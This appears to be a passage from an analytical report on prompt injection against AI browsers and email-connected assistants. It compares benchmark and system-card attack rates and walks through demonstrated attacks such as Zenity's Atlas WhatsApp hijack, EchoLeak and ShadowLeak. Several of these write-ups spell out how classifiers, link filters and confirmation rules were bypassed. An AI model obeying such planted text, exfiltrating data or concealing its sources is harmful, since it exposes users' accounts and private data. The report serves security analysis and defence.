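Sonnet's 19.74% is much higher than the 2.05% of tasks on which unrevised injections succeeded against it in the adaptive experiment, probably because the two tests counted different things. In the first, an attack counted if a judge thought the model had followed the injected text at all. The second required the model to achieve a specified goal, which an agent may not do even after it starts following the attacker's instructions.

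Since models recognise so many attacks, one could check every page before the agent starts work. The drawback is false alarms, because ordinary web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, had the best detection score of the general models but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, wrongly flagged fewer than 5% but missed more attacks.

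The team's own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, is far smaller than these models but had a better overall score than any of them. It wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40% of clean pages, depending on whether it received the page's code or a simplified version. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that reads 200 clean pages a day would trigger two or three false alarms. Screening 1,000 pages cost about 18 cents, against at least $18.95 with a frontier model. But Chen and colleagues trained the detector on one part of their collection and tested it on another, which is the kind of comparison most likely to overstate its performance.

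### What the model makers report

Developers publish the tests and known risks of each major model in a document called a system card. The attack success rates in recent system cards are far lower than those in BrowseSafe-Adapt.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks succeeded in 0% of 129 scenarios, citing Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, worked on web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. For an earlier model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported a 31% browser hijack rate before safeguards were applied.

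Zero successes in 129 scenarios is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an agent might meet, these attackers might still succeed in as many as 2.3% of cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is larger because no sample can include attacks that criminals haven't invented yet.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, had a browser attack rate of 2.64%, which fell to 0% with a setting called auto mode switched on. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card posted on the forum LessWrong, picks out where those attacks succeeded. When Fable's safety classifiers detect possible misuse, they hand the work to an older model. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 were against a fallback model, and 20 of those were against Opus 4.8.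 A safeguard against one kind of misuse had therefore exposed users to a model that was easier to hijack. (29 successes at 2.64% implies about 1,100 attempts, so this percentage counts attempts and not scenarios.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two main tests of indirect injection. OpenAI ran one with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model had already been trained against this kind of attacker. Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks from contests it held in 2026. With Astra's safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

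A smaller experiment in the same card was closer to ordinary browsing. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts urged the agent to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the set-up to bring out the bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often Sol follows such instructions in normal use.

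Gray Swan's results for Anthropic's models look better still. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. But that comparison lists 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's card lists 27.0% for the same number of attempts. The attacks selected or the safeguards may have differed. Because the two sources disagree about the same model, Astra's 8.5% should not be ranked against Opus 5's 2.0%.

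Gray Swan's test also combines coding, tool use and computer use, so it doesn't measure browsers specifically. Attack success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat found a wide gap between settings in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

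The LessWrong commentator concludes from Fable's card that users can in practice assume their agents won't fall for injections, but adds that this could change at any time. Schneier is more careful, saying that prompt injection can't be prevented in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

BrowseSafe-Adapt's results seem to conflict with Gray Swan's, but it did not test Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or Astra. Both tested Sonnet 5, which allows a rough comparison. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against it 5.9% of the time within 15 attempts, and BrowseSafe-Adapt achieved 7.90% of its state-changing goals within 64. Those figures are close for such different tests. Much of the apparent conflict comes from BrowseSafe-Adapt's 40.57% success rate at altering answers, which Gray Swan's test largely leaves out because it focuses on harmful actions such as data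 theft and unauthorised payments.

### Contests and automated attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and concealed it. There were 8,648 successful attacks, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% per model.

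The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Those that had beaten the most robust models worked on the rest 44% to 81% of the time, whereas those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A patient attacker would therefore benefit from developing attacks against the most robust model available. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, which suggests that smarter models will not automatically be safer.

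OpenAI tests Atlas with an automated attacker, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the rewards its attempts earn. According to Fox News, the attacker first tries an injection in simulation, predicts how the agent would reason and act, and refines the text before trying again. Unlike outsiders, it has access to the agent's internal reasoning, and OpenAI hopes this will help it find weaknesses before criminals do.

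This makes it more useful for fixing vulnerabilities than for estimating risk. The resignation letter proved that a particular attack could work, but a single discovery can't establish how often attacks succeed. OpenAI also can't tell from the attacks it has found how many remain undiscovered.

### From a success rate to a loss

Contest participants made about 580 attempts each, on average, and needed about 31 for every success. Thirty-one attempts take little effort if a script can run them against the attacker's own copy of the product, but they would take a long time if each one meant planting a new page and waiting for a stranger's agent to visit. Contestants could also see the whole conversation, while an attacker on the open web may learn nothing from a failure.

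In a sandbox, the agent always reaches the planted text. In real use, the attacker has to get a page in front of an agent whose user has asked for something suitable and has logged in to an account worth attacking. Sonnet 5's 7.90% applies only once these conditions are met. An injection that works 1% of the time would probably fail against one chosen person, but it would succeed about 1,000 times if 100,000 suitable agents read the page before anyone noticed and removed it.

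The private data in BrowseSafe-Adapt was synthetic, and each run ended once the attacker met the goal. A real thief would still have to turn a copied file or an unauthorised order into money before the victim noticed, the bank reversed the payment, or the browser maker blocked the page.

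## Demonstrated attacks on AI browsers

Researchers have also attacked AI browsers as vendors ship them, on real services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Amazon. These attacks have to get past the vendor's filters and confirmation requests as well as the model. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell a rival browser or protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to choose dramatic examples.

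### A login code in a Reddit thread

In July 2025 Brave, a browser company that was building its own AI agent, examined some competing products. One was Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe what happened when a user opened a Reddit thread and clicked the button for a summary of the page. One comment on the page contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until the reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the agent followed the planted instructions:

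1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page through a slightly altered web address, which got around the existing login, and requested a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

An attacker who read that reply could take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after asking for the summary, and no safeguard in Comet interrupted the agent. Brave demonstrated the theft only on a Perplexity account, in a proof of concept with no outside victim. But many services send login codes by email, so an agent that can read a mailbox can get into other accounts too. Brave was extrapolating from this when it warned about banks and company systems.

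Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a fix, but Brave found a day later that it was incomplete. A later version seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave then found that Comet was still vulnerable to the same kind of attack and reported it again.

Brave recommended that browsers ask the user before any sensitive action and keep agent browsing clearly separate from ordinary browsing. Sahib later claimed in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of these recommendations in Atlas. By October 2025, Brave had also found that instructions too faint for a person to see could reach the model through screenshots. Chaikin and Sahib concluded in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the whole category of AI browsers had the problem. Willison (2025) said he was sceptical of browser agents partly because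 such attacks were easy to demonstrate, and noted that Brave's post did not make clear whether the vendors had fixed the new bugs.

LayerX, a browser-security firm that Akamai now owns, put instructions for the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser into a link. When a user opened the link, the assistant could send out data from services the user had connected to it. LayerX called the attack CometJacking. According to *Open Sesame!*, in the newsletter AI Central, Perplexity at first classified LayerX's report as having no security impact.

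### The first tests of Atlas

*ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (Gülen, 2025) reports that on the day OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could make it carry out commands its user hadn't given. In one early test that Futurism covered, Atlas only printed the phrase "Trust No AI". The test showed that Atlas could follow instructions in a document, but nobody lost anything, and getting a model to print a phrase is much easier than getting it to steal a file.

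OpenAI had already limited what the agent could do. According to its help page, agent mode could not download files, install extensions, open other programs or use saved passwords, and it would not log in to the user's accounts without specific approval. These limits ruled out some of the worst outcomes, but they did not protect a website once the user had approved the login.

NeuralTrust, another security firm, found a weakness in Atlas's address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to ChatGPT. If a user entered a malformed link written by an attacker, Atlas could treat its text as a trusted request from the user. NeuralTrust warned that an attacker could make the agent delete files from the user's Google Drive this way, though the victim would first have to enter the link. The flaw can be fixed with ordinary software engineering. Futurism reported that NeuralTrust advised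 OpenAI to have the browser refuse any ambiguous address.

LayerX reported within a week of Atlas's launch that attackers could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between conversations. Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025) describes the planted material as persistent, so it could affect a task the user starts days later on a safe page.

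### Leaks between sites

In January 2026 Trail of Bits, a security firm without a competing product, described related attacks on several AI browsers in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. The attacks ranged from spreading false information to leaking data from one site to another. The firm blamed the browsers for doing too little to isolate the agent's work on one site from other sites.

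A University of Washington team studied seven AI browsers and presented its results in April 2026. Its working attack, against Atlas, leaked information between a page and another page embedded in it. A similar leak might let an advert on a webmail site collect the user's email. In the researchers' example, the user asks for a summary of a safe page that has a malicious page embedded in it. The malicious page contains hidden instructions for the agent to include the embedded content in its summary and enter the summary into a form that submits automatically. An agent that follows them could send a summary of the user's information to the malicious site.

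The researchers found the conditions needed for similar attacks in Chrome with Gemini, Claude's Chrome extension and Comet, but did not carry out the attacks. Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky product and could also do the least. OpenAI and Perplexity declined the team's report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Microsoft, which makes the Edge browser, funded part of the study through gifts, but the university had no security product to sell.

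### BioShocking: a game with wrong answers

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is under a form of mind control. The user opens a web page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to solve it. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, so the agent has to enter 5 as the sum of 2 and 2 to move on. The last step sends the agent to another page to copy some text. That page redirects the browser to the user's work GitHub repository, where the agent copies login credentials and submits them as the answer.

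The attack worked on all six tools LayerX tested: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma). None of the agents flagged the theft as a breach of its safety rules. The credentials were in a plain text file in a controlled test environment, so no real secrets were at risk.

LayerX says the attack works because the game leads the model to act as if normal rules no longer apply. That may be right, but the redirect could also explain much of the attack's success, because the agent was following a link within a game and the link led somewhere else. LayerX reports no comparison with an ordinary puzzle that used the same redirect, which would have separated the two explanations.

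According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch for its extension failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Mascellino (2026) said in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that his publication had contacted the vendors, but he had only LayerX's account of their responses.

LayerX had sent five of its six reports in October 2025 and the one to Anthropic in January 2026, so most of the results were about eight months old when they became public. The Next Web, in *"BioShocking" tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords*, warned that most of the tools might still be vulnerable. That was a reasonable inference from the vendors' responses, not a result of new tests.

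LayerX argued that the attack would have failed if the agent had asked the user before copying anything from a logged-in account. This safeguard only helps if the browser always asks. Atlas's agent had an instruction to ask before sending messages, but researchers at another firm, Zenity, got it to bypass that instruction.

### How Atlas came to message every contact

On 5 August 2026, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, presented a set of attacks on AI browsers at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. The most detailed account is *Grand Theft Atlas*, by the company's research arm, Zenity Labs. The lab chose the Atlas browser because it considered Atlas the hardest target.

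In the demonstration, a user reading a popular thread on X asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter that the post mentioned. A comment the researchers had planted under the post led the agent to their website. The site looked like a genuine sign-up page, but it presented several extra tasks as part of signing up. In this technique, which Zenity calls "intent collision", the planted instructions build on the user's request, and the agent combines the two into one plan.

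Atlas had four safeguards in the way:

1. A classifier, a model trained to sort safe pages from dangerous ones, checked the site. It rejected a crude version that had been good enough to fool Comet. The researchers then noticed that Atlas got further on a small laptop screen than on a large desktop one. The classifier judged only what was on the screen at one time, so they spread the instructions down a long page.
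2. A second classifier looked for prompt injection. It caught the instructions in English but let them through in Hebrew.
3. A third check stopped the agent when it navigated to WhatsApp Web. The researchers found that it was judging whether the user wanted to go there and was not blocking the site outright. A more convincing connection to the newsletter request got past it.
4. Atlas's system prompt told the agent to ask for confirmation before sending a message. The planted text claimed that the site was only a test copy and that the user had already agreed.

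The agent then opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list and sent a message to everyone on it from the user's account. The agent used the service as the user would, so the attack did not involve breaking WhatsApp's encryption. Atlas had turned its status bar red to mark WhatsApp as a sensitive site, and the bar stayed red while the agent sent the messages. A user who was watching might have stopped the attack, but people use agents partly so they don't have to supervise them.

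According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the message invited each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too. The attack could in principle have spread from person to person, like the poisoned emails in Greshake and colleagues' mock mail system, but only through recipients who had a vulnerable agent sign them up while they were logged in to WhatsApp Web. Ordinary phishing has fewer requirements, so the immediate danger was that friends would trust a malicious link because it came from someone they knew.

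### An Amazon order that Atlas could not place

Zenity used the same approach to try to buy something. A similar comment on X sent Atlas's agent to Amazon, where the user was signed in. The agent put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it did not press the final purchase button. The researchers spent a couple of days trying to make it do so, without success. They concluded that ordinary code blocked the click regardless of the model's output.

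They got the order through by having Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the purchase. Rufus placed the order without any planted instructions, because the request came from the customer's account and looked like the customer's own. (It also told the agent that an Xbox was on its way.)

Rufus was a confused deputy in David C's sense, but Amazon had no obvious way to know that. OpenAI's rule was sound and held against every direct attempt, but it covered only one button, and the purchase could also go through a chat box. To prevent the purchase, OpenAI would have had to block every route to it on every shopping site, or Amazon would have had to require a confirmation that only the customer could give.

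Neither demonstration had a victim outside the research team, but both went further than the laboratory tests, which usually use synthetic data. The messages went out through the real WhatsApp service, and Amazon accepted the order.

Zenity called Atlas the most hardened AI browser it had tested. That claim makes Zenity's own attack look more impressive, but the details it gave support it. Atlas refused the simple page that worked on Comet, and it had no access to the computer's files or the services running on it. The researchers needed a convincing website, several changes of approach and another company's AI before their attack succeeded.

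Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI replied on 17 February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Gulf News reports that by the time of the conference, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Zenity said that no patch existed, because the attack relied on the agent's intended function of reading pages and acting on them. Both statements can be true, since the updates may have made the attack less likely to work but not impossible. Zenity gives no success rate for Atlas before or after the updates.

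OpenAI had already scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August, four days after the talk, and was directing users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Those products may not have the exact weaknesses that Zenity found, but they still read pages written by strangers while logged in to the user's accounts.

### More than 20 issues in five products

The Atlas attacks were part of a larger study in which Zenity found more than 20 security issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* groups them into six families, so the total includes variations on the same weaknesses. The table gives one of the more serious outcomes for each product.

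| Product | Where the researchers planted text | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Comet | A calendar invitation | Read files on the computer and took over a 1Password password vault |
| Gemini in Chrome | Browser history | Deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
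| Copilot in Edge | Browser history | Leaked the user's browsing history |
| Atlas | Browser history | Gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository |

The attack on Claude in Chrome began with an ordinary request to summarise the latest emails, one of which contained invisible instructions. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains that the extension had a tool for running code inside open web pages, and that the agent would normally refuse openly malicious code. Zenity's researchers hid theirs in an outside software package, so the agent saw only a harmless-looking command to load it. They also requested password resets and login codes for the user's other accounts and had the agent read the replies in Gmail, a more ambitious version of Brave's attack on Comet. Zenity says this worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. When Zenity reported the problems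 in December 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic classified them as "informative", and SecurityWeek described them as still unpatched in August.

In the Comet attack, the user asked the agent to accept a meeting invitation. Hidden text in the invitation sent the agent to a website with further instructions, and from there to the computer's files. The password theft also required the user's 1Password extension to be unlocked. Zenity (2026) first announced these findings in March. Perplexity responded by blocking the agent from addresses that open local files, a fixed rule of the kind security engineers recommend. Zenity got around it twice by writing the addresses in forms the filter did not recognise. Like the Rufus case, this shows that a fixed rule blocks only what its list covers.

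In the history attacks, one click by the user or the agent added false entries to the browser's history, which the agent later read as facts about the user. Zenity also used some agents to reach programs running on the user's computer, and through one such program it used Comet to take full control of the machine. A criminal who reproduced these results could do far more harm than spam does, but the attacks depended on the victim running particular developer tools, which most people don't have.

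### Attacks that begin with an extension

Some widely reported hijackings of AI browsers are a different kind of attack, in which the attacker first needs to get a malicious extension (a small program that adds features to a browser) onto the victim's computer. The attacker might disguise the extension as a useful tool or take over one that people already have.

LayerX's "Man-in-the-Prompt" attack uses a browser extension that can read and change the text in a chatbot's input box. LayerX researcher Gispan showed that such an extension could enter its own question into ChatGPT, send the answer to an attacker and remove the traces. He did something similar with Gemini's side panel in Google Workspace, which could search the user's email and documents. The extension needed no special permissions. LayerX says that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension installed, but that figure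 counts all extensions, and the attack requires a malicious one.

In the ClaudeBleed attack of May 2026, LayerX used another browser extension to take over Claude in Chrome. Claude's extension accepted commands from any code running on Anthropic's claude.ai site, without checking who had put the code there. Anthropic added permission prompts, but AI Central reports that LayerX got past them within three hours by switching the agent into a mode that acts without asking for permission.

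In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published "BragJack", an attack that worked against Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026), from the Russian magazine Хакер, explains that each browser lets a trusted web page, such as Perplexity's own site, send commands to its agent. Weizman's browser extension altered the traffic to that page and added its own code, which could then send commands too. On Comet, it made the agent open the victim's email, summarise the messages and send the summary to another address.

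Weizman calls this "prompt forcing". The attacker's command reaches the agent through the channel reserved for the user's commands, so training the agent to resist instructions planted in web pages would do little to stop it. Vendors can fix it like any other software bug, by checking more carefully who is allowed to send commands. Google did so in January 2026 and Microsoft in July. According to Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données*, the five vendors paid Weizman $20,500 in total, ranging from $600 for the flaw in Claude to $7,000 each for those in Chrome and Comet.

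An attacker with a malicious extension can often read the victim's webmail without an AI. The agent adds more danger when it can reach things that extensions normally can't. In Chrome, BragJack got access to local files and potentially to the camera and microphone. A theft carried out this way would not be evidence that an attacker could do the same with only a web page or email. Weizman knew of no attacks outside his research.

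### What the researchers arranged in advance

Every demonstration of planted text depended on the user making a particular request. Some of those requests were very common, such as summarising a page or an inbox, but few people ask an agent to solve a puzzle on an unfamiliar website. The email and calendar attacks worry security researchers more because an attacker can send the text to a chosen person and wait for a routine request.

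The researchers also prepared the accounts, so the user was already signed in to Gmail, WhatsApp Web or Amazon and, in one case, had an unlocked password manager. Many people keep several of these open, but fewer of them use a browser agent. Gulf News described adoption as modest in August 2026, partly because the agents are slow.

Zenity also kept changing its website until Atlas carried out the whole task. The result depended partly on screen size, which an attacker can't control. None of these write-ups reports how often the attack succeeded on a new user, so a video of a complete theft might show an attack that nearly always works or one that worked only after many failed attempts.

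The vendors' later patches make the current risk harder to judge. OpenAI fixed BioShocking in Atlas and then retired the browser. Perplexity's fixes for Comet repeatedly proved incomplete, and Anthropic did not treat Zenity's email attack as a flaw that needed a patch. A fix also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the weakness beforehand. Brave's attack on Comet worked for at least several days after Perplexity learned of it, and LayerX's reports went unanswered for months. The researchers could not observe other users' browsers during that time.

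These gaps are easy to miss once public databases record the demonstrations. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Zenity's work, *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), treats the WhatsApp messages as harm to users, although it also describes the attack as a proof of concept. A count of breaches that included such entries would include tests that researchers ran on themselves.

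## Demonstrated attacks on assistants connected to email and files

Researchers have also attacked assistants connected to email and files, which an attacker can often reach with a single email. In most of these attacks, the attacker plants instructions in an email, a document or a shared chat, and the assistant reads them while searching private data to answer a user's request. If the assistant follows them, it puts some of that data where the attacker can collect it.

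Getting the stolen data out is often the hardest part of an attack. Some assistants can't send email, so attackers use features the product already has, such as displaying links and images. The web address of a link or image can contain the data, and the attacker's server receives the full address when a browser opens it.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an early case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. In February 2024 researchers found that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. The attacker would receive the data only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon's Q assistant for businesses had a similar flaw, which Amazon fixed by no longer displaying links.

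### EchoLeak, step by step

In 2025 a start-up called Aim Security found a way to do without the click. Aim sold protection for AI systems, and its researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot was built, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They named the result EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives Aim's own account of the chain:

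1. The attacker emails an employee. Copilot answers questions by retrieving related passages from mail, files and chats, so the researchers wrote a long email in many sections. Each had a different workplace heading, such as staff leave, followed by the same instructions. Whatever the employee asked about, one section had a fair chance of matching.
2. Microsoft's classifier checks the email for planted instructions. The researchers had worded theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let them through.
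3. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal material, and the planted text tells it to add the most sensitive information it has to a web address.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common form that does the same thing.
5. The researchers had Copilot present the address as an image. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything.
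6. Copilot's page could load images only from approved sites. One approved site belonged to Microsoft Teams and included a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams passed the address, secret included, to the attacker's server.

The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source in its answer. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

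The "zero-click" attack still depended on the employee using Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in Ravia's account nothing happens until the employee asks Copilot a question that brings up the email. Ravia writes that questions on various topics did this, but doesn't say how often.

The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to the vulnerability record reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft's score is higher because the company assumed that an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and slightly alter data, whereas the database's score covered only the theft of data. Both scores describe how bad an attack could be. Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA separately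 entered "none" under exploitation.

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix a flaw like this. He said it took that long partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn what kind of flaw it was.

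Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft didn't explain how it had checked, but the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service, so it may have had records to search. Microsoft was much better placed to know whether data had been stolen than any customer whose Copilot had hidden the email.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the EchoLeak attack the first known case of prompt injection being weaponised to steal data from a production AI system. That wording could mislead someone counting breaches, because although the product was real, the only people known to have stolen data with EchoLeak were the researchers testing it. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that criminals used it.

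### ShadowLeak and the data that left from OpenAI

The data stolen in EchoLeak left through the employee's own browser, so a company that monitored its computers' traffic had some chance of noticing, though a request to Microsoft Teams was unlikely to stand out. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT that the security firm Radware disclosed in September 2025, the stolen data did not pass through the company's computers, so monitoring their traffic could not reveal the theft.

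Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail. The attacker sent an email about a company restructuring, with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent followed those instructions and took an employee's name and address from another message. It then opened a URL containing these details, which the instructions presented as a staff directory. The site belonged to the attacker, who received the details when the agent opened it.

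The researchers needed several attempts to make the attack work. Deep Research refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside site, and refused again when they disguised it as the user's own request. It also found the attacker's web address suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. ChatGPT displayed part of the agent's reasoning, which helped the researchers see why each attempt had failed. They made some progress by naming the agent's tool for opening pages and telling it to keep trying. The agent still wouldn't put readable personal data in the address, so they finally told it to encode the data first, claiming this was for security.

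After that, the attack succeeded in every test, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Radware also wrote both the victim's request and the email to be stolen.

In EchoLeak, the attacker needed the Teams service because Copilot's page loaded images only from approved sites. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses Deep Research could open. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers and contacted the attacker from there, so neither the user's screen nor the employer's network showed anything unusual. Radware sensibly recommends monitoring what agents do and comparing it with what the user wanted, though it was also recruiting testers for its own agent-protection product.

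Radware reported the attack on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged the flaw on 3 September. The fix stopped that version, but Radware later bypassed it with modest effort, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. The new version, ZombieAgent, again sent data from OpenAI's servers and also planted entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory so the attack could continue in later conversations.

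### A shared clipboard between ChatGPT accounts

ChatGPT can write code and run it in a container, a sealed-off computing environment that isn't supposed to have internet access. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described a hidden path from these containers to the outside. A single malicious prompt could leak the user's messages and uploaded files through it. OpenAI closed the path. Check Point, which sells security products for AI, concluded from the case in *When AI Trust Breaks* that companies need an independent layer of security on top of AI products.

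On 8 September, Check Point Research published a second exit, which led to other ChatGPT accounts instead of the internet. Code often needs ready-made software packages, and the containers fetched these from an internal OpenAI service. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't contact each other, but they could all reach that service. It also let them attach notes to the packages it stored, and any container could read notes left by any other. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how the researchers used this:

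1. The attacker's ChatGPT session leaves instructions in a note.
2. The victim opens a shared conversation, or uses a prompt, that the attacker has prepared. It tells the victim's ChatGPT to check the notes during its next reply.
3. ChatGPT reads the instructions, collects email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and leaves it in another note.
4. It answers the victim's question as usual, and the attacker's session picks up the data.

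The victim's part happened entirely within one reply. The notes could hold only a limited amount of text, so the researchers split longer data into pieces.

This attack required more from the victim than EchoLeak did, because the victim had to bring the attacker's text into ChatGPT. But people do share conversations and copy prompts from strangers, and the first text could be short and fairly innocuous because the real instructions came later. Those instructions arrived from inside OpenAI's systems, so a filter that scanned only the shared conversation would have missed them.

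OpenAI fixed this vulnerability too. The Gmail theft that TechRadar describes was Check Point's own demonstration, though the article's headline could give the impression that strangers had been reading people's mail.

### Encrypted instructions for Grok

Attackers can get planted instructions past a filter by encrypting them. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that starts when the user asks for a summary of a web page. The page contains an encrypted passage, the key and an explanation of how to use it. A filter that classifies text can't interpret the encrypted passage, but Grok can run code, so it decrypts the passage and follows the instructions inside. In Adversa's demonstration, those instructions made Grok send the user's chat history to an outside server.

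People have long used simple codes to hide instructions from filters, but a model can often decode those without running a program. Strong encryption forces it to run one. Adversa argues that this makes the attack more effective because the instructions then appear as the output of the model's own code, which the model treats as more reliable than a web page. This explanation is plausible, but Adversa reports no comparison with the same instructions in plain text, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from this and how much from getting past the filter.

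Adversa, which sells security for AI agents, reported the attack to xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. It published its findings the next day but withheld the working text. Google did better with a related problem in Gemini, where Adversa's success rate fell sharply over the summer. That attack was a jailbreak rather than a theft, using the same trick to make the model produce content it would normally refuse.

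### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's most direct answer to data theft is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off many of ChatGPT's outside connections. OpenAI announced it for enterprise plans in February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) and extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting disables the risky tools "deterministically", according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026), so they stay off however persuasive the planted text is.

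The list of restrictions in Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) is long:

- ChatGPT can read only saved copies of web pages, so it never contacts a live site that could log the request.
- Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, don't work.
- ChatGPT can't download files, though users can still upload them.
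- On personal accounts, it can search data that OpenAI has already copied from a connected service, but it can't query the service live or change anything there.

On managed company accounts, the last restriction depends on which apps and actions the administrator allows. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory or conversation sharing, and it doesn't limit network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

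OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, presents the setting as one that gives up useful features to reduce the risk of data leaving. With it on, planted instructions can still reach the model through an upload or a saved page and distort its answer. In June, Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" includes a way to send information out, wrote of the setting in *OpenAI Help* (2026), "This looks really good to me."

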